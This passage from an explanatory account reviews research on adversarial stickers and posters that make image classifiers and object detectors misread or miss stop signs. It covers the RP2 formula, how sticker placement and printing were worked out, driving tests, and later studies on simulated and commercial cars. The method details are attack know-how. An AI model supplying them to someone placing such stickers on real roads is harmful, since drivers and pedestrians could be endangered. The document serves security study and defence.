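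The song and the DNA exploited a programming mistake, and a check on the length of the input would have stopped them. But an image classifier can misread a sign even when its software runs as its programmers wrote it. The fault is in what the model has learned, so there may be no line of code to correct. The lab's experience of looking for neglected inputs was therefore more useful in machine learning than its knowledge of buffer overflows.

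This progression from songs and DNA to road signs is an interpretation. Roesner and Kohno make a narrower connection. They write that in 2011 they anticipated real-world objects made to trick an AR system, but had not studied this directly in AR. They add that later research, including their own on physical attacks, showed the threat was real. They do not say that the AR work led to the stop-sign study. The DNA work is unlikely to have led to it, because the stop-sign paper first appeared in July 2017, a month before the team presented the DNA paper.

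The people involved are a more direct explanation for the lab's move into attacking machine perception. Earlence Fernandes studied smart-home security as a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, then came to Washington as a postdoctoral researcher. He already knew the lab because he had written a 2014 report with Kohno, Roesner and others about keeping separate profiles on one phone. Ivan Evtimov was a doctoral student at Washington, and most of his papers with Kohno from 2017 to 2021 were about machine learning.

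Michigan contributed at least as much as Washington did to the move into attacks on machine perception. Kevin Eykholt, the first author of the stop-sign paper, was a student at Michigan, where Fernandes's former adviser Atul Prakash had his group, and Michigan hosted the project's website. Fernandes seems to have been the main link between the two universities. Machine-learning researchers had already been fooling image classifiers for several years. The security researchers brought experience with attacks on physical products, where an attacker has to cope with distance, angle and bad light.

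## How can stickers make an image classifier misread a stop sign?

In 2017 a team from four universities stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign and photographed it from fifteen positions. Anyone looking at the photos would still see a stop sign, but an image classifier labeled every photo as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign.

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) described the attack and the method behind it, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. Three of the eight authors were at Washington (Evtimov, Fernandes and Kohno), two were at the University of Michigan, two at the University of California, Berkeley, and one at Stony Brook University. They listed themselves alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) published a revised version, *Robust Physical-World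 Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, at a computer vision conference, with Eykholt listed first and a ninth author, Chaowei Xiao.

An image classifier combines the numbers that record each pixel's color with numbers learned in training to calculate a score for each possible label. It then outputs the label with the highest score. Someone who has the learned numbers can work backward through the calculation to find out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly lighter or darker would raise the score of a wrong label.

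Changing one pixel usually has little effect on a classifier's output, but many small changes add up. The stop-sign classifiers used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. As a simplified example, if a small change to each number added 0.01 to the score for "Speed Limit 45", changing all of them would add about 31.

### An attacker who can reach the sign but not the car

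Most earlier research on adversarial examples assumed that the attacker could edit the picture file before the classifier processed it. Evtimov and colleagues thought this made little sense for a car. An attacker who can edit pictures inside a car's computer has already broken into the car, and could instead replace the whole picture or attack the other control software.

The researchers assume an attacker who has no access to the vehicle's computers and cannot tamper with the classifier's training data. The attacker can put something on a road sign but can't control the trees or buildings behind it. The goal is to make the classifier give one particular wrong label, which is called a targeted attack.

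The attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its learned numbers. The researchers chose this attacker to help people design defenses. A defense that works against someone with full knowledge should also work against someone who knows less. The researchers cited Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

The researchers also pointed out that adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another, so an attacker might be able to design stickers using a substitute. They did not test this with their own stickers and listed it as an open question. The experiments show what an attacker with a copy of the classifier can do, but not how well the attack would work without one.

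*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) considers an attacker who puts a sticker on the camera lens. The paper criticizes attacks like the one on the stop sign because the attacker has to alter every object separately and a person who inspects the object can see the alteration. Both points are fair, but the attacker then needs physical access to the victim's camera. A sticker on a lens affects only that camera, wherever it goes, while a sticker on a sign could affect every passing car that uses a vulnerable classifier.

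The work aimed to find risks early, as the Washington lab's research usually did, according to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), a summary from the Tech Policy Lab, a University of Washington center that Kohno co-directed.

### Printed pictures, eyeglass frames and a turtle

Three other groups had already taken adversarial examples out of the computer, one of them only days before the stop-sign paper appeared.

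Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether an altered picture would still fool a classifier after it was printed and photographed. They used Inception v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. Their simplest method changed every color value by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction made the correct label less likely. The largest change in the printed pictures was 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, which looks like faint noise. They printed the pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone from roughly straight ahead.

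The classifier correctly labeled 79.8% of the photos of unaltered pictures but only 36.4% of the photos of altered ones. An attacker can do better by choosing the picture. When the researchers selected pictures that already fooled the classifier with high confidence on the computer, about 95% still fooled it after printing.

A subtler method gave the opposite result. It altered each picture in many small steps toward the label the classifier had considered least likely. The classifier got only 1% of the altered pictures right on the computer, but 60% after they were printed and photographed, compared with 71.1% for unaltered pictures in the same test. Kurakin and colleagues thought the method relied on delicate relationships between pixels, which the printer and camera destroyed.

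They had done nothing to help the pictures survive printing, so their results were a minimum. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina did try to make their pattern survive printing. They attacked face-recognition software with a pair of glasses. They printed a colored pattern on glossy paper, for about 22 cents, and stuck it to the front of ordinary frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture.

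They developed two ideas that the stop-sign team later used. They searched for a pattern that would work across a set of photos of the wearer rather than just one, and they made the search avoid colors their printer could not produce.

The results varied a lot from person to person. The software identified a 41-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his photos, but another man as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. These conditions are realistic for a face scanner at an office door, but conditions vary much more for a camera in a moving car.

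The third group was at OpenAI. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a blog post from July 17, Athalye (2017) responded to a claim from the week before that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because they see each object from many distances and angles. Athalye agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. In one example, the classifier mistook a picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by as little as 0.2% restored the correct label.

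The answer was to include the enlargement in the search. Athalye and Sutskever called this method expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The attacker chooses a range of conditions, such as sizes, rotations and brightness levels. At each step, the computer applies a random sample of these conditions to the picture and looks for changes that work well on average. A later version of the paper applied the method to solid objects, the best known being a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 labeled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

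The stop-sign paper appeared later the same month. Evtimov and colleagues cited Athalye's first results in it, and the later turtle paper described the two projects as concurrent, so it is hard to say who was first. Evtimov and colleagues called RP2 "the first algorithm that generates physical adversarial examples", but Sharif and colleagues had generated some the year before. The narrower, more defensible claim is that the stop-sign team altered part of a real outdoor object, left its surroundings alone, and tested it from a moving car.

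### Four obstacles outside the computer

Evtimov and colleagues named four problems that an attacker has to solve before an adversarial example will work on a real object.

A car's camera sees a sign from far away and then close up, from different lanes and in different light. The stickers have to fool the classifier in most of these views.

Many digital attack methods spread their changes over the whole image. On a road, an attacker cannot alter the sky or trees behind a sign, and that background looks different from every position.

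A change too faint for a person to notice may also be too faint for a camera. Sharif and colleagues had found that altering a whole face on the computer required changing the average pixel by only 1.7, while printing an alteration and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9, about thirteen times as large.

**Printing error.** Printers can't produce every color a screen can, and they reproduce many of the others inaccurately.

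To get around the camera problem, the researchers used visible changes that were meant to look like something else, such as fading or graffiti. This was a reasonable decision in 2017, though later work suggests that faint changes can also work. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a repeat of Kurakin's experiment in which the search used the classifier's answers to photographs of the printouts to correct for the damage done by the printer. Changes of between 2 and 16 on the 255-point scale then survived, and in many cases the classifier got all of the photographed pictures wrong. However, the experiment used flat printed pages, which are easier to attack than a sign by a road.

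### The formula, one term at a time

RP2 is a search for the best alteration, and a formula defines what "best" means. The simplest version has only one photo of the sign. Call the photo x, the alteration δ (delta), the classifier f, and the label that the attacker wants y\*. The computer looks for the δ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), y\*)

The second part, J, is the loss. It measures how far the classifier's answer is from the one the attacker wants, so it is near zero when the classifier labels the stop sign a Speed Limit 45 with high confidence. The first part, ‖δ‖, is the size of the alteration, and the number λ (lambda) sets how heavily size counts. A higher λ favors alterations that are harder to see over ones that work better. Machine-learning researchers usually study norm-bounded perturbations, which have a fixed size limit, but this formula only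 penalizes large changes.

To solve it, the computer starts with some alteration, calculates which small change to each pixel would lower the total, makes those changes, and repeats. This calculation requires the classifier's learned numbers, which is why the attacker's full knowledge matters.

**Many views.** An alteration that works in one photo may fail in the next. The researchers therefore took k photos of the sign, x₁ to xₖ, and averaged the loss over all of them:

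λ‖δ‖ + (1/k) Σ J(f(xᵢ + δ), y\*)

The symbol Σ means adding up the losses for all the photos. The same δ appears in every loss, so the computer cannot tailor δ to one view. For one attack, the team used 34 photos taken from different distances and angles and in different light.

Eykholt and colleagues also added synthetic views by randomly cropping and distorting photos and changing their brightness. They argued that simulation alone, as in Athalye's method, could miss physical effects that nobody had thought to simulate. The turtle paper argued that taking and preparing so many photos for each object is laborious and sometimes impossible. Both criticisms are valid. Photographing a stop sign 34 times is easy enough, but a solid object that can turn in any direction would need far more photos.

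To keep the alteration off the background, the researchers multiplied it by a mask, M, a grid the size of the picture with a one wherever the attacker may change a pixel and a zero everywhere else. Multiplying by zero removes any change outside the permitted area. The mask can cover the whole face of the sign or only a few patches, so it also determines how the altered sign looks to a passer-by.

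The sign is in a different place in each photo, and it looks narrower from the side. A patch pasted at the same point in every photo would sometimes land on the sky. The 2018 version therefore includes an alignment function, Tᵢ, which moves, resizes and tilts the patch to match the sign in photo i. The computer can then treat the patch as a sticker fixed in one place on the sign.

The last term is the non-printability score (NPS), which the team took from Sharif and colleagues. For each pixel in the alteration, the computer measures how far its color is from every color the printer can produce and multiplies those distances together. It then adds up these products for all the pixels. If a pixel's color matches one the printer can produce, one of the distances is zero, so the product is also zero.

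Suppose a printer could make only black, with a value of 0, and white, with a value of 1. Black would score 0 × 1 = 0. A dark gray with a value of 0.1 would score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a middle gray would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The search would therefore move toward black and white. To find out which colors a real printer could produce, Sharif and colleagues had printed a large palette, photographed it, and reduced the result to 30 representative colors.

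With all the terms in place, the computer looks for the δ that minimizes

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + (1/k) Σ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\*)

The researchers then print the alteration and put it on the sign.

### Where to put the stickers

The formula determines the colors inside the mask, but a person has to decide where the mask goes. The team first made masks shaped like the words LOVE and HATE, which looked like ordinary vandalism. These masks worked only some of the time, and the researchers suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little influence on the classifier.

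To find the parts that mattered, they ran the search twice with different ways of measuring the size of an alteration. The L1 norm adds up the changes to all the pixels, ignoring whether each is up or down. The L2 norm squares the changes, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The difference between them is easiest to see by comparing two alterations:

| Alteration | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
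| One pixel changed by 10 | 10 | √(10²) = 10 |
| 100 pixels changed by 1 each | 100 × 1 = 100 | √(100 × 1²) = 10 |

The two changes are the same size by the L2 norm, but by the L1 norm the one spread over a hundred pixels is ten times as large. A search that uses L1 therefore tends to change a few places and leave the rest of the sign unchanged.

In the first pass, the researchers let the mask cover the whole sign and used the L1 norm. The changes gathered in several small regions, which showed where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers drew rectangles over those regions to make a new mask, then ran a second pass with this mask and the L2 norm to work out the colors. For the first classifier, this produced plain black and white rectangles. The researchers thought the colors were so extreme because a small area needs a large change to have enough effect.

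The rectangles did better than the letters, which supports the idea that position matters. But the two designs also differed in shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

Making the stickers also took some trial and error. The team printed the whole altered sign at life size, cut out the colored parts, and used the rest of the sheet as a stencil to position them on the real sign. White stickers on ordinary paper did not look fully white on camera, so the team switched to photo paper, which reflects more light. They also made the stickers larger than in the computed design. A stop sign is 30 inches wide and the classifier's picture is 32 pixels wide, so even if the sign fills the picture, each pixel covers about an inch. When a photo taken from far away or from the side was shrunk to that size, the edges of a small sticker blended into the red around it. A larger sticker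 kept more pure black or white in the middle.

Someone who had worked only with image files probably would not have known to make any of these adjustments. The published success rates depend on them as well as on the formula.

The researchers also altered stop signs with posters. They let the mask cover the whole sign, printed the result at full size, cut it into an octagon and laid it over the real sign. Because the change could spread over the entire surface, it was much fainter, and the sign just looked faded.

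### Tests in the lab and from a moving car

There was no standard way to test a physical attack, so the researchers proposed one with two stages. The first uses photos taken under controlled conditions, and the second tests the object in the kind of situation where a machine would encounter it.

In the controlled stage for road signs, the researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, at distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 meters). They used five angles at 5 feet, up to 60 degrees to one side, then three angles at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and only the head-on view at 25, 30 and 40 feet. They photographed an unaltered sign from the same positions.

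For the second stage, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and recorded video while driving toward the sign, starting about 250 feet away and going no faster than 20 miles per hour. They then took every tenth frame. For safety, they did this in a mostly empty parking lot, using a sign they owned that a team member held up.

The team attacked two classifiers, which it had trained itself because it could find no public one for US road signs. The first was trained on a collection of American signs. The collection had 47 types of sign, and the team kept the 17 with the most pictures, leaving 4,083 pictures for training. This classifier identified 91% of the test pictures correctly. The second had a different design and used a larger German collection, in which the team replaced the German stop signs with American ones. It was 95.7% accurate. In both stages, the classifier received pictures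 already cropped to the sign.

The success rate is

(settings where the classifier labels the clean sign correctly and gives the altered sign the attacker's label) ÷ (settings where the classifier labels the clean sign correctly)

The condition about the clean sign keeps the attack from getting credit for positions where the classifier would have been wrong anyway.

The LOVE and HATE stickers show how this works. The first classifier labeled the clean stop sign correctly in all 15 settings, with an average confidence of 96.8%. With the stickers on, it gave the attacker's label, Speed Limit 45, in 10 settings. It gave "Yield" in one and the correct label in the other four. The targeted success rate is therefore

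10 ÷ 15 = 66.67%.

Counting any wrong label as a success would include the Yield result and raise the rate to 11 ÷ 15 = 73.33%. Of the five failures under the stricter count, four were at 5 feet and one was at 10 feet, from 30 degrees to the side. The stickers worked every time from 15 feet or more.

Evtimov and colleagues reported these results for road signs:

| Alteration | Classifier | Label the attacker wanted | Lab photos | Frames from moving car |
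|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded stop-sign poster | First | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| LOVE and HATE stickers | First | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | Not tested |
| Rectangular "art" stickers | First | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Rectangular "art" stickers | Second | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Right-turn poster with faded arrow | First | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | Not tested |

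The rectangular stickers for the two classifiers were different, because the researchers ran the search separately for each.

In the test from a moving car, the rectangular stickers failed mainly when the camera was less than about 5 feet from the sign. The researchers said this did not make the attack less serious, because a car that close could not stop in time. By their figure, a car going 30 miles per hour needs at least about 45 feet to stop, so their reasoning seems right. They also expected that adding close-up photos to the search would fix the close-range failures.

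Each lab result comes from only 15 photos, so a single photo changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. The frames from the car came from two drives for each attack, and neighboring frames look much alike, so 33 frames are much weaker evidence than 33 separate attempts. The tests also didn't deliberately vary the lighting, and nothing blocked the view of the sign. They are good evidence that the attack can work across a wide range of positions, but they give only a rough idea of how often it does.

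The success rate also doesn't reflect the classifier's confidence. With the rectangular stickers at 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier gave Speed Limit 45 a confidence of 37% and Stop 31%, and this counted as a full success for the attack. A car that ignored low-confidence answers might have avoided that mistake. That approach would have helped less with the second classifier, which was at least 95% confident in the wrong speed limit at every setting from 20 feet outward. At 15 feet, the second classifier mislabeled the sign with 98% confidence from straight ahead but labeled it correctly with 90% confidence from 15 degrees to the side.

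### Would a person notice?

Anyone can see the stickers, so the attack also depends on people not caring about them. Evtimov and colleagues wrote that they designed the stickers to "hide in the human psyche", since drivers are used to vandalized signs. In an FAQ that UC San Diego quoted in a news item about Kohno's part in the work, the researchers said casual observers were unlikely to suspect anything.

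They had no data on this and called for a user study to test it. A driver would plausibly ignore a few rectangles on a stop sign, but a road crew might still clean them off, and the attacker can't choose how soon. In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) later studied the related question of whether people in a self-driving car can detect such attacks and predict what the car will do next. The driver might have to take over, so it matters whether a sign that would otherwise look harmless still looks harmless to someone who knows that a machine has to read it.

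### A microwave and a mug

The two classifiers that the researchers had fooled were small, and they had built both themselves. In the 2018 version, Eykholt and colleagues also attacked Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and Athalye had used. Stickers on a microwave oven made it label the oven as a phone in 90% of the photos, and stickers on a coffee mug made it label the mug as a cash machine in 71.4%. The researchers photographed both objects from shorter distances than the signs because the objects are smaller.

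The team had not trained Inception v3, which sorts images into a thousand categories, so these results make it unlikely that the attack depended on a peculiarity of the team's own road-sign classifiers. The mug is also some evidence against the criticism that RP2 works only on flat objects, although a turtle that people can photograph from any side is a harder case.

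## Would altered signs fool a real vehicle?

Altered stop signs can fool some cars on sale, but most published attacks have failed on most of the cars researchers tested. The evidence that a vehicle would then drive through the junction comes from simulation. In 2017 it was unclear whether anyone could reliably fool a moving camera, and a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign doubted it.

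### A sign seen from many distances

In July 2017, shortly before the stop-sign paper appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a self-driving car sees each sign from too many distances and angles for such an attack to work. They tested YOLO, an object detector fast enough for live video. An object detector finds the objects in a whole scene, draws a box around each one and labels it.

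They altered pictures of stop signs with three existing methods, printed them on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. With one method, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs from 0.5 meters, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 meters, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alteration had almost no effect at that distance.

One set of patterns hid the signs from the detector better at 1.5 meters than at 0.5. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance, which an approaching car soon passes. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still recognize the sign.

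They also fixed a webcam to the windshield of a Lincoln MKZ, attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognized it in the rest.

These tests were weaker than the paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs from 1.5 meters, so an attack had few correct detections to prevent. The researchers acknowledged that their attack needlessly targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs. More importantly, none of the three methods was designed to produce a pattern that works at several distances. Nicolas Papernot, who studied adversarial examples at Pennsylvania State University, suggested in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that a more sophisticated attacker would do that. Athalye did it within days with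 a picture of a cat, but that picture fooled a classifier, so it remained unclear whether the same could be done to a detector.

### Finding a sign is harder to disrupt than labeling one

In October the Illinois group ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower but usually more accurate detector, on the stop-sign team's photos and videos. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The stop-sign team also supplied full-resolution videos, and the detectors did well on those too.

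Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to the close cropping of images in the stop-sign study. The sign filled the picture whether the camera was 5 or 40 feet away, so cropping removed much of the variation in distance that the attack was supposed to withstand.

A detector gets no such help, and its boxes are usually a little off. The sign may be too far left in one box and too small in another, so an adversarial pattern has to work at many positions and sizes. The detector can also use the surroundings, such as the pole and the road, and it works from more detail. Each prediction in the version of YOLO that Lu and colleagues described draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers' 32 by 32.

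There is also more to suppress. A classifier gives one answer per picture. YOLO v2, a later version, divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and considers five boxes in each:

19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 boxes.

An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to make sure that none of them reports one.

The Illinois group wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, and that finding such an object, or proving that none exists, was an important problem. They also said that an attack on a road-sign classifier was of no particular interest in itself, because no car receives neatly cropped pictures of signs. This seems a little harsh, since a detector contains a classifier, but they were right that the 2017 experiments could not settle what a car would do.

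Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged the cropping in the revised stop-sign paper and tested its effect. They repeated the rectangular-sticker attack using partly random crops that still contained most of the sign. The first classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on average, down from 100% in the earlier lab photos. For the second, the rate fell from 80% to 60%. The first classifier still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases and the second in 100%, so careful cropping had done more to produce the attacker's chosen label than to cause errors in general.

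The attacker had full knowledge of the classifiers, which the team had trained itself, and the study had other limits too. The test drives were slow and followed a straight track, so the camera never filmed the sign while the car was turning or changing lanes. Eykholt and colleagues also expected a real car to classify the sign by a vote over several frames, as the Illinois group had suggested, but they did not build such a system.

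### Hiding the sign from the detector

By December 2017 both sides had fooled a detector. The Illinois researchers used videos of a camera approaching stop signs to search for a pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average confidence that a stop sign was present. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports that a tiny change was enough for a single picture, but a pattern had to be large and obvious to work across a whole video. The researchers printed three such patterns and drove past them. Two fooled the detector only occasionally, and the third, which was much more extreme, worked better, though the researchers thought a tree behind the sign might have helped by reducing the contrast.

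The stop-sign team announced its own result that month in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) gave the full account in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Three of the nine authors were at Washington, and Eykholt, of Michigan, was again first author.

They kept the search method behind the original stickers but gave it a new loss, suited to a detector:

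J(x) = the highest stop-sign probability in any box in scene x.

Suppose the detector assigns three boxes stop-sign probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The search lowers the 0.8 until another box has the highest probability, then lowers that one. Once the highest probability is below the detector's threshold, the detector reports no stop sign. The researchers called this a disappearance attack.

They also had the computer place the sign at a random position and angle in the scene at each round, because early patterns had failed as soon as the sign moved. In addition, the search penalized *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The search therefore favored smooth patches over fine speckle, which a camera loses at a distance.

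The team tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming from 30 feet away until the sign left the picture. They designed both for YOLO v2, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether the attack would also work on another detector. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Detector | Place | Poster | Stickers |
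|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 210 of 247 (85.0%) |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 84 of 209 (40.2%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These results answered the Illinois group's main question by showing that a physical pattern could fool a detector from a range of distances. But the attack was much weaker outdoors, especially against the detector the attacker had not studied. The stickers worked least well when part of the sign was no longer in the image.

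The team also tried a creation attack, in which stickers make the detector identify a stop sign where there is none. The search for sticker patterns first raised YOLO's confidence that a box contained any object, then the probability that the object was a stop sign. When the team put several stickers on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The researchers called this work preliminary because they had spent much less time on it.

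In a blog post that appears on Robohub as *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, the team wrote that a real autonomous vehicle "would not see the STOP". The 2018 paper more cautiously called the effect on a complete vehicle an important open question, since a car combines many frames before it acts. The Washington lab had answered critics of its first car study by attacking the whole car from a distance, but other researchers did most of the equivalent work on altered signs.

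### From missed frames to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, asked whether these attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed signs from three published attacks, including the 2018 stickers, filmed them at the roadside from 45 to 4 meters away, and measured how often detectors found them at each distance. They then put those rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulated car also missed it 60% of the time at that distance.

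The simulated car had software for tracking objects, planning and braking. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. None of the attacks made it cross the stop line.

The measurements for the 2018 attack on YOLO v2 show why a high success rate can be misleading.

| Distance from sign | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
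| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over equal stretches of road, counting the last meter as one stretch, the attack hid the sign 71.2% of the time. But most of that figure comes from beyond 20 meters, where YOLO v2 could not detect an ordinary sign either. The stickers made a difference only in the last ten meters, where a car going 25 miles per hour should already be braking.

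The camera's position probably mattered too. When Wang and colleagues copied the original outdoor setup, in which the camera moves straight toward the sign, they got a success rate of 61.0%, close to the published 63.5%. When the altered sign was at the side of the road, as it would be in traffic, the detector found it much more easily from 5 to 10 meters away.

Tracking protected the car as well. A tracker starts following an object after a few detections in a row and drops it only after missing it for many frames in a row. One setting that Wang and colleagues tested later required 40 misses. If an attack hid the sign in 70% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of 40 misses in a row would be

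0.7⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000006.

In practice, neighboring frames look alike and are not independent, so the true chance is higher. But an attack that works in most frames can still fail completely if the car detects the sign occasionally. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) had already reported that tracking makes an attack harder but does not rule out a carefully designed one.

Wang and colleagues then designed such attacks. Earlier methods had practiced on small and large images of the sign equally often, which is not what a camera sees. A sign of width L at distance D appears with width

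s = fL / D,

where f is the camera's focal length. At a steady speed, the number of frames at each apparent width is proportional to 1/s², so a camera records about four times as many frames with the sign 50 pixels wide as with it 100 pixels wide. The researchers matched this distribution. They also concentrated on the stretch of road between the farthest point at which the detector can see the sign and the last point at which the car can still stop.

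With both changes, the simulated car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. The redesigned stickers for YOLO v2 succeeded in all ten runs at 25 miles per hour. Another attack, on the newer YOLO v5, succeeded in only one of ten runs at 25 miles per hour, even after an extra adjustment, but in eight at 30 and all ten at 35. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where it looks small and the attack is stronger.

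So tracking stopped the attacks designed without it in mind, but failed to stop those redesigned to get past it. The redesigned attacks still required detailed knowledge of the detector, which someone attacking a commercial car would not normally have.

### Four cars on a parking-garage roof

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was probably the first paper to report that altered signs had fooled a commercial car. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the car's sign recognition in real driving, and the attack required no access to the car's software. The result comes from one car, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

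Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four, all popular models from 2023 or 2024. Two could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limits, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers used three published methods for hiding a sign and designed each attack on two publicly available detectors, hoping it would transfer to the cars. This gave

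5 functions × 3 methods × 2 detectors = 30 combinations.

The researchers drove each car past each sign three times on the roof of a parking garage, on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car should have shown the driver the sign but didn't.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time, both on the stop-sign function of the same car. One of the two used the stop-sign team's method, and the other used a method from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018). The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when an attack designed for one detector was tried on another. The third method had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' test, but it failed on all four cars here.

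UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had shown "for the first time" that stickers on road signs can confuse self-driving vehicles, with possibly hazardous results. But the 2019 test had come earlier, and most of the attacks had failed. The 6.7% figure is also not the risk to any one driver, because two attacks worked in every trial on the vulnerable car and none did so on the others.

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the failures. They placed a sign in front of a stationary car for one second, removed it, waited a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognize it.

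This may help explain why every attack on speed limits failed, since all three cars with that function remembered signs. It does not explain the stop-sign results, because the car that missed the altered stop signs also remembered signs, while the other car with a stop-sign function had no such memory and resisted every attack. The cars' detectors probably differ in ways that outsiders cannot see.

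The cars also moved slowly in the tests. At the garage's limit of 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 meters to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. The extra time gave the cars more chances to recognize the sign, so the same stickers might work better on a road.

### Maps and other sensors

A car with a map of stop signs could stop at one it had failed to see. The garage experiment could not test this, because no map would have included a temporary sign on a roof. Many ordinary cars may lack this protection. Of the thirteen leading brands that Wang and colleagues found to offer sign recognition, twelve mentioned only cameras in their manuals or on their websites. Self-driving taxis may be better protected, but the study did not include any.

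Other sensors can keep some missed signs from causing a crash. The Drive's *Research shows how self-driving AI can be hijacked*, an article about signs carrying written instructions for AI models, argued that a car that misses a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. But radar cannot read a speed limit sign, and the car may have little time to brake if a building hides the other vehicle until the last moment.

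### Making a sign appear

Memory protects a car from attacks that hide signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones, because the car has to make the mistake only once. Suppose an attack has probability x of working each time the car has a chance to store a sign, and there are m independent chances. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the chance of hiding the sign is 1/32, or about 3%, and the chance of creating a false one is 31/32, or about 97%. The real difference is probably smaller, since a pattern that fails at one moment is likely to fail at the next.

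Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing*, using measurements of printed signs. When the attacker had to design the attack on a different detector, the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for creating one. They did not try creating a stop sign on the four cars, so the 64.2% figure is still a prediction. They also did not test the original 2017 attack, which makes a car read one sign as another. Its effect would depend on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory.

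A false stop sign could make a car brake suddenly in traffic. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured whether a simulated vehicle would stop for one. Its attack worked from about 30 meters away, which gave the vehicle more time to react to the false sign than an earlier method that worked from about 15 meters.

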